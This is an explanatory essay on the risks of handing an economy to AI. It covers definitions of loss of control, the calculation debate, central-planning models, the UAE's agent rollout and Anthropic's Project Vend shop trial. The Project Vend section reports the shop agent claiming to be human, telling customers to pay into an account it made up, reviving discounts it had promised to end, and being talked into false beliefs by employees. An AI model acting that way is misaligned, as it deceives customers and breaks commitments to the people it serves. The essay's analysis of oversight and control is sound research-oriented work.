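# Handing a whole economy to one AI system: the risk of irreversible failure and the case for gradual deployment

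## What would be handed over, and what would it mean to lose control?

An AI-run economic system is one in which artificial intelligence makes and carries out decisions about production, distribution or infrastructure, instead of only advising people. Software that starts and stops power stations fits this definition, but software that forecasts demand and leaves an engineer to choose which stations run does not. A grid company that replaces the forecasting software with the station-running software makes a handover, which is a transfer of decision authority from people and existing institutions to an AI system. A handover may also bring central management, in which one decision-maker, or one tightly linked system, directs functions that separate bodies would otherwise run. The worry is that a country will hand many such functions to an unproven system, everywhere at once, and be unable to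 restore the old arrangement when the system fails.

An invented country can illustrate the choices. It has ten regions with equal populations and needs, each with its own grid control room, freight planners and food wholesalers. The government is considering one AI system for three jobs in all ten regions: electricity dispatch (choosing from minute to minute which power stations run, and how hard), freight (choosing which lorries and trains carry which goods) and food distribution (choosing how much each warehouse sends to each shop). The jobs depend on one another because cold stores need power, some power stations need fuel deliveries, and food needs lorries.

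### The size of a handover

The size of a handover depends on how many functions it covers, how much territory it covers, and how much authority the AI receives. Three functions in ten regions make thirty posts the AI could take over, and a government that begins with freight in one region hands over one of them. This count is crude because the posts differ in importance. A bad dispatch order on the power grid can black out a city at once, while a late lorry usually delays somebody by a day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists factors that affect how bad a loss of control could be, including the importance of the processes an AI system touches and the permissions it holds, such as permission to start financial transactions.

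Authority needs to be graded more finely than function or territory. Engineers have long used scales for this, which the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an AI agent (software that takes actions as well as answering questions) by the role it leaves to its user. The user may be an operator who directs everything, a collaborator who shares the planning and the work, a consultant who is asked for preferences, an approver, or an observer who can only watch. For most purposes, three settings are enough: the AI advises, acts with approval, or acts alone.

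"Acts with approval" covers a wide range of arrangements, though. One grid engineer might sign every dispatch order, while another might see only the orders that meet a risk condition set in advance, so that most decisions go through unseen. On the five-level scale, "approval" means the second arrangement.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. Designers can require a very capable agent to ask before each step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. So a government does not have to give a system more authority just because it has improved. Withholding that authority may still be hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that organisations that deploy AI can come under pressure to loosen limits on permissions when those limits cost money or slow work down.

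The speed of a handover is separate from how centralised it is, though arguments about handovers often confuse the two. Suppose all ten regions switch on AI systems on the same night, each from a different supplier and under its own regional authority. All thirty posts change hands within hours, yet the country has no central manager. Now suppose one national system takes over a single region each year. This handover is gradual, but after ten years one decision-maker runs everything. Going slowly gives people time to notice faults before the next step, while keeping systems separate limits how far a fault can reach. A country that only goes slowly may still end up with a single system whose failure affects every region.

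### Control as setting and achieving goals

Official definitions of loss of control mostly concern control over the AI itself. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

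*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens without anyone's action, or a lottery they hope to win, since they can't win it reliably. The paper calls whoever sets a goal an "entity" and whatever the entity uses to reach it a "system". The two can overlap. A government, for example, sets a goal for the country and is also part of the system that pursues it.

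For an economy, the more useful definition of loss of control is that people can no longer set goals for a system they depend on, or can no longer reliably achieve those goals. Citizens of the ten regions want light, food and deliveries, and the ability to change their minds about priorities. An off switch for the AI helps them only if the food still arrives after someone presses it. Chin and colleagues derive four requirements, and handing over an economy could violate any of them.

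People must be able to set goals and later change them. Chin and colleagues describe an organisation that buys an AI system at great expense, later wants different goals, and finds that changing or replacing the system costs too much. In the ten regions, the government might tell the dispatch system to supply electricity at the lowest cost, then decide after two hard winters to pay more and keep extra stations in reserve. If that change requires a complete rebuild that the treasury cannot afford, the country goes on receiving cheap electricity, as it first asked. Every performance report looks good, but the country has lost control of its electricity policy because it can no longer change it.

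The system must also run a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Sensing can fail when the data leave people out. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a bus company plans its routes using data from people who use its timetable app. Elderly passengers rarely appear in the data, so the company cuts routes they ride. A food distribution system that learned demand from card payments could similarly underestimate demand in villages where people pay cash. Deciding can fail even with accurate inputs. In the 2010 "Flash Crash", ordinary trading algorithms reacted to one another in a rapid feedback loop and briefly crashed the stock market. Acting fails when the right order arrives late or at the wrong depot.

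Requiring human approval does not guarantee effective oversight. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea advertised a tumbler it called a "tank", with a slogan that, by the company's account, was generated by an AI tool. Seven people had reportedly taken part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed without opening the attachments. The slogan was reportedly added later and never reached the approvers. A grid engineer who approves hundreds of dispatch orders in a shift could easily do no better.

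The third requirement is enough capacity to handle disturbances. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called this requisite variety, meaning that a system's range of responses must match the range of disturbances it faces. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter fails in a blizzard if it lacks the power or if somebody has capped its output to save fuel. Klarna, a payments company, reported in 2024 that an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and had settled routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for human staff. The company cut staff, but service on unusual cases then worsened, and the chief executive conceded that cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Klarna's early figures may well have been accurate, but they measured speed on common problems, not the capacity for rare ones that the company had given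 up. The same problem has higher stakes in freight and food, where planners matter most on the few days that are not ordinary.

Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. Wells Fargo, an American bank, faced accusations that it had pushed staff so hard to raise the number of accounts per customer that they opened fake ones. This raised the number but harmed the bank's real purpose. Parts can also clash. Two booksellers on Amazon once used automatic pricing rules that reacted to each other until a book cost more than $23 million, too much for either to sell it. In the ten regions, a dispatch routine might save money at the evening peak by cutting power to large industrial users, which might include the cold stores that the food routine depends on.

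That last clash is a fair argument for a single system, which could weigh the electricity saved against the food spoiled. But Chin and colleagues point out that alignment and capacity often conflict. A delivery company that dictates every turn keeps its drivers on plan but also stops them from getting round a blocked road. A national system that held all ten regions to one plan would have fewer clashes to settle, but perhaps also fewer local responses to draw on.

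### Losing control when no AI has gained it

Chin and colleagues argue that disruption by AI can be enough for people to lose control, whether or not any AI acquires it. They reject the assumption in many popular accounts that control passes from people to a machine, as if there were a fixed amount of it. Suppose the national freight system crashes and the regional planners no longer have current records of where each lorry is. Neither the government nor the AI can then direct freight, so control has been lost without anyone gaining it. AI can also add to other institutions' problems, as when easily made fake evidence reaches courts faster than they can check it.

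Gruetzemacher makes a related distinction between adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental loss of control, which results from how people have arranged things. People may depend on AI for so long that they lose essential skills or the collective ability to switch it off (one route to what researchers call gradual disempowerment), or several AI systems may interact too fast for anyone to intervene. A country can therefore ruin its food supply with an AI system that intends no harm. Evidence that a particular AI does not seek power addresses only the adversarial risk.

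People can also hand over a task without losing control of it, as a shepherd controls a flock through a dog without directing each sheep. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation does not by itself disempower people so long as they keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The ten regions could let an AI dispatch all their electricity and remain in control of it, provided that they could change its instructions and run the grid some other way if they had to. It is much less certain that they could still do these things after ten years of not doing them.

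The definition from Chin and colleagues is awkward because it makes loss of control very common. They count a person missing a train or a company damaging goods as a loss of control, and they let whoever sets the goal decide what "reliably" means. We can use the definition to identify what has gone wrong, for whom, and at what level, but to distinguish a nuisance from a disaster we also have to ask about recovery.

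### Recoverable and irreversible failures

A failure is recoverable if people can restore a working arrangement at a bearable cost before lasting harm sets in, and irreversible if they can't. Klarna's mistake was recoverable because the company could hire people again.

Whether a failure means losing control depends on its scale. Chin and colleagues observe that a delivery company that loses one truck sends another, but if an earthquake stops most of its drivers, it loses control of deliveries altogether. Similarly, if one of the ten regions loses its entire food supply, the other nine can cover the gap by each supplying about 11 per cent more than usual, assuming they have the stocks and the lorries, but if all ten fail together, no region is left to help.

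Recovery time matters just as much. Suppose warehouses and shops hold five days of food when the distribution system fails, and experienced planners can get deliveries moving by hand in three. The country has a difficult week, but the food doesn't run out. If the same fault strikes ten years later, when the planners have retired and rebuilding manual distribution takes three weeks, people go hungry for more than a fortnight and some of the harm is permanent. These figures are invented, but any real handover has its own reserves and recovery time, so nobody can judge from the software alone whether a failure would be irreversible.

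Existing definitions disagree about whether loss of control must be irreversible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) finds that the European code's definition does not necessarily imply irreversibility, whereas the international report's implies that no clear way back exists. The playbook itself grades events by severity and by how hard they are to stop. Gruetzemacher separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. Irreversible failure, as defined above, includes the impossible cases and the costly ones in which control returns too late. It does not require the end of civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki reserve their most serious categories for extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and insist that evidence of severe disruption does not establish any of these. For example, a famine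 in one country could be irreversible for the people who die in it but still fall far short of all three.

Such failures can start with a malfunction, with wrong goals or data, or with capture. In a malfunction, the system doesn't work as designed, as when an update corrupts the freight schedule. Stix and colleagues argue that such faults might still occur occasionally even if researchers learned how to give AI the right goals. With wrong goals or data, the software runs as designed, but the design or the data about the country is wrong. A food system told to minimise cost per delivery might serve remote villages last every week, even with no errors in its code.

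Capture means that a small group gains control of a system meant to serve everyone. A ministry might send food first to the regions that voted for it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that harmful human use can begin with a system working exactly as intended, which makes capture hard to detect by testing for errors. Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is meant. The ministry can still set its goals and achieve them, but the people of the other regions cannot.

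## Why might one AI run an economy better than many separate decision-makers?

The basic case for central management is that a single system could weigh many trade-offs for all ten regions, such as the one between saving electricity and keeping the cold stores running. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether any central body could do this for a whole economy, and AI has reopened the argument.

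### The socialist calculation debate

After the First World War, Otto Neurath proposed and partly introduced central planning in Bavaria. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920 that planning without markets could not work. As Dapprich and Greenwood explain in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (2024), Mises assumed for the sake of argument that the planners meant well and already had a list of the final goods people needed. They would still have to decide how to make those goods.

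Suppose the planners must supply a fixed amount of electricity. They can build a dam, which takes a lot of concrete, or coal stations, which take more miners and more railway wagons. Tonnes of concrete, hours of mining and days of wagon use can't be added together. In a market they have prices, because builders, power companies and other buyers bid against one another for them. But if the state owns all the cement works, mines and railways, nobody trades these things and no real prices form, so the planners can't tell which method is cheaper. Some socialists proposed measuring everything in hours of labour. Mises objected that this ignored the scarcity of other things, such as natural resources.

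In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board could set prices itself. In Lange's scheme, people would still choose their jobs and buy consumer goods in markets. The board would announce prices for the things firms use in production, then raise the price of whatever ran short and lower the price of whatever piled up. Lange could cite a 1908 proof by the Italian economist Enrico Barone that a planner with complete data could, in principle, calculate an efficient plan.

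In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Friedrich Hayek rejected the assumption that a planner could have complete data, arguing that much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns "particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, knows which vessels would otherwise sail half-empty this week. Such knowledge is scattered among thousands of people and quickly goes out of date. Some of it is tacit, meaning that the people who have it could not put it into words for a planner. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without collecting it. When cement gets more expensive, builders use less of it without needing to know why.

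In his final reply, published in 1967 after his death, Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" that modern computers could replace. Soviet scientists had hoped for the same thing earlier. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* recounts that in 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to help allocate resources without market prices.

### Computing a plan and obtaining the data

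Lange's reply addresses the computing problem, which is how to work out a good plan from data the planner already has. But Hayek's main objection concerns the knowledge problem of how the planner gets that data.

An economy with two products can show the difference. Each unit of freight uses 0.2 units of electricity, for electric trains and depots, and each unit of electricity uses 0.1 units of freight, to deliver fuel. Households want 90 units of electricity and 40 of freight. The country must then produce 100 units of electricity, since freight will use 10 of them, and 50 units of freight, since the power stations will use 10. School algebra is enough to work this out for two products, but doing it for millions was once overwhelming, and Gosplan, the Soviet planning office, took months to balance its figures by hand.

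Computers have made this problem much smaller. Paul Cockshott, a supporter of computerised planning, projects that a modern supercomputer could calculate a five-year plan for an economy of 200 million products in 22 minutes, as Dapprich and Greenwood report. The figure is an extrapolation, because researchers have so far run such calculations only on small test economies.

The 0.2, though, is an average over many depots, and faster calculation does not reveal how each depot differs. One foreman may know that his depot could use half as much electricity if it loaded at night. If he never mentions it, or never has a reason to try it, even a perfect calculation will use the wrong number. In *AI and Political Economy*, Robson and Tosi quote the economist Daron Acemoglu, who has also warned about concentrated power, asking whether Hayek would be happy with central planning if planners had vastly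 more computing power.

### A model of when the centre does better

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI eases both problems. Its model has a headquarters and two local managers, say of two cafés in a chain. Each party decides how much effort to put into improvements that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and afterwards they share the proceeds. People who expect a small share make less effort, so the better arrangement is the one that gives the parties stronger reasons to make an effort. The model compares central ownership, where headquarters owns both cafés, with local ownership, where each manager owns one.

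The result depends on two numbers. The gain from coordination, λ (lambda), is the factor by which extra effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of only one. A λ of 1 means coordination adds nothing. Local autonomy, α (alpha), is the fraction, from 0 to 1, of a manager's extra output that she could still achieve with her own café if headquarters were not involved.

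The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value. Each party receives the average of what it adds to the business, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. Three parties can join in six orders. Let v be what a manager's extra effort adds when she works with headquarters and one café.

- In two of the orders the manager joins last. Her effort then adds the same amount whoever owns the cafés, so these orders make no difference to the comparison.
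- In one order she joins when only headquarters is there. Her effort adds λv if headquarters owns both cafés, and v if she brings her own.
- In three orders headquarters has not yet joined. Her effort adds αv if she owns her café, and nothing if she doesn't.

Leaving out the part that never changes, her reward for effort is λv/6 under central ownership and v/6 + 3αv/6 under local ownership, so the central reward is larger when λ is greater than 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns everything, so when λ is above that threshold, all three parties invest more and the business produces a larger surplus.

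A manager who could achieve half as much on her own has an α of 0.5, and λ must exceed 2.5. If she could achieve a tenth as much, λ need only exceed 1.3. In the ten regions, grid controllers probably have a low α, because a control room can do little without the rest of the network. A food wholesaler with its own suppliers and customers has a higher α. The case for central electricity dispatch could therefore be good even if the case for central food distribution is poor.

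The model can also represent Hayek's objection. Suppose only the manager of the second café can use what she knows about her customers. When headquarters works with the first manager alone, the second café is useless to them, even if headquarters owns it. The first manager's reward then no longer includes the coordination gain, and local ownership produces the larger surplus. But if headquarters can acquire the knowledge along with the café, the reward includes the gain again and the threshold of 1 + 3α still applies.

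Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI makes this transfer possible by turning records into searchable data, learning skills from data on experts at work, and finding patterns that no person could list. They accept that AI may also make local control practical where it was not before, by giving a regional planner everything that headquarters knows. They still expect the centre to have the advantage where λ is high and α is low.

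A larger version of the model deals with computing. It has N managers, and headquarters can process only K of their assets in time to coordinate them. Central ownership produces more surplus if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 managers and an α of 0.1, λ must exceed about 2.2 when headquarters can process 50 assets, but only about 1.1 when it can process all 100. The difference is large because an asset that headquarters owns but cannot process gets no benefit from coordination, while its manager has lost the reward of owning it. More processing capacity could make central control the better option even if coordination became no more valuable.

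These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can still do better when λ is below the threshold, for instance if headquarters' own effort is especially valuable. The larger version assumes that λ stays the same no matter how many assets headquarters coordinates, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call a strong assumption.

A bigger limitation for a national handover is that the comparison leaves out the risk of system-wide failure. In the model, headquarters either coordinates an asset or doesn't get to it. It never sends the same bad instruction to all 100 managers. λ is high where activities depend heavily on one another, and faults may well spread furthest there. So some of the conditions that make central control productive in the model could also make its failures worse in a real country.

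### Evidence from shops

Most of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's detailed evidence comes from American retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and whether to call in more staff. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 its system was generating restocking orders for each store. Central managers, not store managers, chose what each shop sold.

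Over the same period, the share of American retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter by 2017. The share of the four largest retailers rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research in which firms that invested heavily in information technology grew larger.

This evidence fits the model but doesn't isolate the cause, because chains also grew by buying rivals and expanding into new areas. More importantly, these companies planned centrally inside a market. Walmart's suppliers and customers could go elsewhere, and if its ordering system had failed, other shops would have stayed open. Its success is good evidence that a headquarters can direct thousands of shops, but weaker evidence that a government could direct a whole economy with no competitors left.

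Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider three forces that could keep decisions local. First, AI may never capture some knowledge, particularly about rare situations with little data, where people still often do better. Second, even if AI makes every decision, distance can favour several AI systems over one. A rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth, and a trading system can lose money in the milliseconds a message takes to arrive. Third, people may want other people in charge. Competition law can block mergers, privacy law can stop firms from pooling data, and voters may insist on human judges and pilots.

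They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. But they add that local decisions may work better in periods of turbulence or uncertainty, when people must react quickly to immediate conditions. A country could easily be in such a period during a handover.

### Parson's "Max"

*Max* (Parson, 2020) is a thought experiment about an AI of that name in charge of an economy. Parson thinks the old debate between Lange and Hayek stalled because both were guessing about future technology, so he assumes that Max has all the computing power it needs. He does not assume that Max has all the data. Goods remain scarce, people still choose what to buy, many still work, and firms still exist.

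In the version Parson calls Quantity Max, the AI tells every firm what it will receive and what it must produce. He rejects this version because human managers could abuse their discretion, not because the AI would lack computing power. A bakery manager with a quota of a thousand loaves, for example, can use poor flour, sell some of the good flour privately and overwork the staff. Better calculation won't remove this problem as long as managers have some discretion and can hide how they use it.

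Price Max sets all the prices instead, and leaves firms to make what profit they can. The bakery then has a reason to save flour and to bake bread that people like. But Max must now gather the information about costs, technologies and tastes that buyers and sellers would otherwise reveal when they bargain. Parson thinks it plausible that much of the data already exists, since large companies run supply chains by algorithm. He admits that tacit knowledge is harder to obtain, and calls his assumption that Max could manage this "contestable".

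The version he prefers, Pigovian Max, lets buyers and sellers agree prices and then adds a tax or subsidy to each transaction. The name refers to Pigovian taxes, which charge people for harm they do to others. If a lorry journey costs the customer £100 and does £15 of damage to the health of people along the road, Max adds a £15 tax. It can also subsidise benefits that the market underpays for, such as the spread of knowledge, and remove the excess profits of monopolies. However, traders who expect Max to adjust the price may bargain less hard or try to game the adjustment, so Max might have to check some prices with its own calculations.

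Pigovian Max corrects separate decision-makers without replacing them, so it requires handing over much less control than Quantity Max does. If it stopped, firms would presumably still have suppliers, customers and prices to trade at, whereas firms that relied on Quantity Max would not know what was coming or where to send their products. A country might therefore get some of the benefits of central management, such as less pollution and weaker monopolies, without letting an AI direct production. However, an error in Max's adjustments could still distort every market at once.

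Somebody must also tell Max what to aim for. Parson suggests that a legislature could set a few main values, such as how much inequality matters, how much weight to give the future, and how much consumption to give up for a better environment. He warns that anyone who could influence these values even slightly would gain unprecedented power.

Parson describes three ways a country might adopt Max. Small communities could try it first, a government could take over planning systems that giant companies had built for themselves, or the country could switch everywhere at once, perhaps during a religious holiday, when business is quiet. He thinks a sudden switch is unlikely, because people would want to know that Max worked before they agreed to it, and only long testing could show that. He makes an exception for an economic crisis severe enough to weaken the opposition. That is worrying, because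 a government in such a crisis would also have the least time for testing.

### Does the knowledge exist before the market creates it?

Pigovian Max takes its starting prices from the market, so it relies on the process that Hayek defended, as Parson acknowledges. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, go further, arguing that no advance in computing can replace competitive discovery in markets. Kirzner, in *The Economic Calculation Debate*, credits the original debate with helping Austrian economists develop this view of the market.

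Boettke and Candela distinguish information, which somebody can write down independently of the market, from economic knowledge, which people create by trading. For example, when a wholesaler starts selling chilled ready meals in remote villages, nobody knows what the villagers will pay, including the villagers, who have never had to choose between a ready meal and something else. The wholesaler guesses a price, a rival tries a lower one, and one of them loses money. People know only after this whether the idea was worth the lorries and the electricity. A planner could not have recorded this knowledge earlier, because it did not exist.

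If they are right, the case for centralisation has a gap. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat local knowledge as an asset that managers hold and AI can move. Moving it to headquarters might work well at first, but if central control also ends the trading that produces new knowledge, the plan will slowly go out of date. The Walmart example does not resolve this problem, because Walmart's data come from customers choosing among competing shops.

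Boettke and Candela describe the essential task as finding which of the technically possible ways to produce something are worth using. Dapprich and Greenwood, who defend planning, reply that software can do this. A planner enters many possible methods, and the program finds the best combination for a given set of goods. It also produces shadow prices, which measure how much the plan would improve with one more unit of something scarce. If one more lorry would let the national plan deliver 40 more crates a day, the shadow price of a lorry is 40 crates a day. A depot manager could use that figure to judge a new idea much as a business owner uses a market price.

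For consumer goods, they describe a system in which people spend tokens in shops. The planners raise the token price of whatever sells out and lower the price of whatever is left over. When a product's price is high compared with its cost, they make more of it. This answers part of the objection, since the villagers would show what they wanted by what they bought, but it does so by bringing back something close to a market.

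Dapprich and Greenwood concede that their planning model works at the level of whole sectors, not individual firms, and that planning every location would be far harder to compute. They also leave open why a depot manager who doesn't own the depot would look for improvements. They conclude only that Boettke and Candela's side has not won the debate, which seems fair.

An AI planner could also make discoveries by experiment. Parson suggests that Max might encourage firms to offer new products, adjust prices slightly and watch what people buy. He expects modest results, more like changes in fashion than new technology. In a market, many people back different guesses with their own money, and one system trying small variations might not try the same range of ideas.

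Samothrakis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, supports computerised planning but agrees with much of the criticism of it. He points out that earlier proposals start from a table of existing products and what each one requires, like the 0.2 and 0.1 in the two-product economy above. A planner who used the 2023 table would, after much effort, have an economy in 2030 that was perfectly planned for 2023. Targets would also distort behaviour. A factory ordered to make 100 loaves has an incentive to skimp on quality, and more detailed orders lead to more sophisticated cheating.

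He was also pessimistic about tacit knowledge, which he thought machine learning had so far failed to capture. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, writing a year later, cite systems that learn from experts at work. This part of the disagreement is factual, and better AI could settle it. Boettke and Candela's objection would remain even if AI captured every skill people now have, because it concerns knowledge nobody has yet.

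Samothrakis proposes a more limited form of planning, in which an institution would work alongside the market and concentrate on basic goods with many uses, such as tools, processed materials and standard parts. Local producers and households would decide what to make with these goods. The institution would also guarantee a minimum of necessities. Because whoever controlled it would have great influence over production, he wants its staff to serve for only five to seven years, alongside citizens chosen by lot.

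In the ten regions, such a planner might secure flour, fuel and spare parts but leave bakers to decide what to bake. It would need far less local knowledge than Quantity Max, since demand for flour changes more slowly than demand for any particular cake. But it would be responsible for the goods people need most, so even this limited planning would need a fallback.

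## How much has been handed to AI so far, and how well does it perform?

No government seems to have given an AI even the limited planning job that Samothrakis proposes. The nearest case is probably the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which announced in April 2026 that it would move half of its government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. Most of the other evidence about AI doing economic work comes from much smaller trials, many involving vending machines.

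### The United Arab Emirates' plan

The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said the agents were for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), from the state news agency WAM. He also said the government would judge ministers, directors general and whole agencies partly on how quickly they implemented the change. In a post on X quoted in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*, he listed the measures of success as "speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI".

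The announcement also promised to phase in the change across ministries and to assess performance and impact continuously before any wider rollout. The two promises could conflict. A minister who spends six more months testing a permit agent because it makes too many mistakes is following the phased plan but will score badly on speed. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026) reports that in May the Cabinet told each ministry and agency to form a team, headed by its minister or chief, to carry out the change and set the targets and indicators for evaluating it. Ministers under pressure to move quickly therefore help design the evaluations that could slow them down.

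So far the UAE's federal government has mostly deployed AI that helps its staff. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes the first four agents, which work in procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. The customer service agent, for example, finds information for the employee dealing with the customer. In September the prime minister unveiled a Cabinet adviser of 32 AI assistants. They analyse policies and laws and make recommendations to ministers, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026).

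AI acts more directly in some of the seven emirates, which have their own governments. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) describes a feature of Abu Dhabi's services platform that renews certain licences without waiting for the holder to apply. In Ajman, an AI assistant can renew a trade licence. If the business needs a new tenancy contract, the assistant first arranges one with another department.

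The minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, said in October that every federal agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning, and that both people and AI systems audit the logs. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* also gives his explanation of the 50 per cent target. Officials mapped all government services and found that about 70 per cent could tolerate some use of AI, while the risk of a mistake was too high in the rest. He called any effect on a person's livelihood "a red line". To reach half of all services, the government must therefore convert about five of every seven that it considers suitable, which leaves limited room to drop agents that fail.

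### What "half" could mean

The share of an economy handed to AI depends on whether one counts sectors, services or operations. A hypothetical agency has ten services. Five are simple renewals that bring in 95,000 applications a year, and five are difficult claims that bring in 5,000. If AI takes over either group, it handles half of the services, but the renewals account for 95 per cent of the applications, while the claims account for only 5 per cent and probably include most of the decisions that could ruin somebody.

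Dubai's electricity and water utility shows how fast such a count can rise. WAM reports that the utility turned 16 of its 21 services into "AI-enhanced, autonomous services" in less than 90 days. But 13 of the 16 rely on one framework for reconciling payments, so a single piece of automation may account for most of the total. The other three deal with activating supplies and responding to technical reports. None of the 16 involves deciding which power stations run, the decision that would matter most in a handover of the grid.

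The count also depends on how much the AI has to do for a service to be included. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of Reem Finance, says the target is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, especially simple ones with many users. He thinks problems of trust and accountability still hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

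Official wording has shifted towards the weaker meaning. The guiding principle of an August workshop for more than 100 federal officials was "human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The strategy the Cabinet approved on 25 November aims for "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026).

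The change in English wording is weak evidence that the government has lowered its ambitions, because translation may explain some of it. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) calls the same technology "assistive AI". The Arabic term in Emarat Al Youm's *بحضور حمدان بن محمد.. حكومة الإمارات تعلن الدفعة الأولى من شركاء منظومة* literally means something like "assistant AI", but the newspaper prints the English words "Agentic AI" beside it.

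The November strategy's other numerical targets include cutting the time that government operations take by at least half and improving the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90 per cent. An agency that already decides 90 cases in 100 correctly can't become 90 per cent more accurate, so the target presumably means 90 per cent fewer errors, in this case one instead of ten. An agency could appear to meet the accuracy target by checking less thoroughly for errors.

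At the same meeting the Cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will develop and run their agents, with a single gateway for access. Two days later the government announced 17 suppliers. Emarat Al Youm's list includes the Emirati company G42, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. Ministries will therefore be able to choose between models, but they will use the same gateway to reach them.

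Under the plan, many agents work for separate ministries on matters such as permits, passports and tax audits. Firms still decide what to make and what to charge, so this is a long way from one AI running an economy. If every permit agent stopped tomorrow, people would have to queue for permits, but bread would still reach the shops. Like the handover in the ten regions, though, the plan covers many functions in a short time and gives them a common component, the gateway. A fault there could affect every ministry that has no other route to its models.

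### AI agents in charge of a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is more useful than the UAE as evidence of how well an AI can manage resources by itself, although the business was tiny. In the first phase, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, and its partner Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a checkout tablet. The AI, which they called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, answered customers and decided when to reorder, and Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves.

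The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send money to an account it had made up. It also offered a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When somebody pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days. At one point it claimed to be a person and said it would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

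For the second phase, the partners switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. They gave Claudius better tools, including records of its customers and what each item had cost, and prompted it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes. Because of them, Claudius quoted higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were more realistic.

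A second AI agent, which Anthropic appointed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it arrived, but it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic says the chief executive ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. The AI auditors in the UAE's control tower could have the same problem if they resemble the agents they audit.

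By this stage Claudius dealt well with honest customers, but determined ones could still fool it. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Another employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that a human employee had won the job. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later tested a version in their newsroom. It began with $1,000 and, according to Futurism, went broke on purchases that included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

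These people were trying to break the system, and Anthropic had added no special defences, so we can't infer from these episodes how often an ordinary shop would go wrong. But a national food system would attract people with much stronger motives than getting free snacks.

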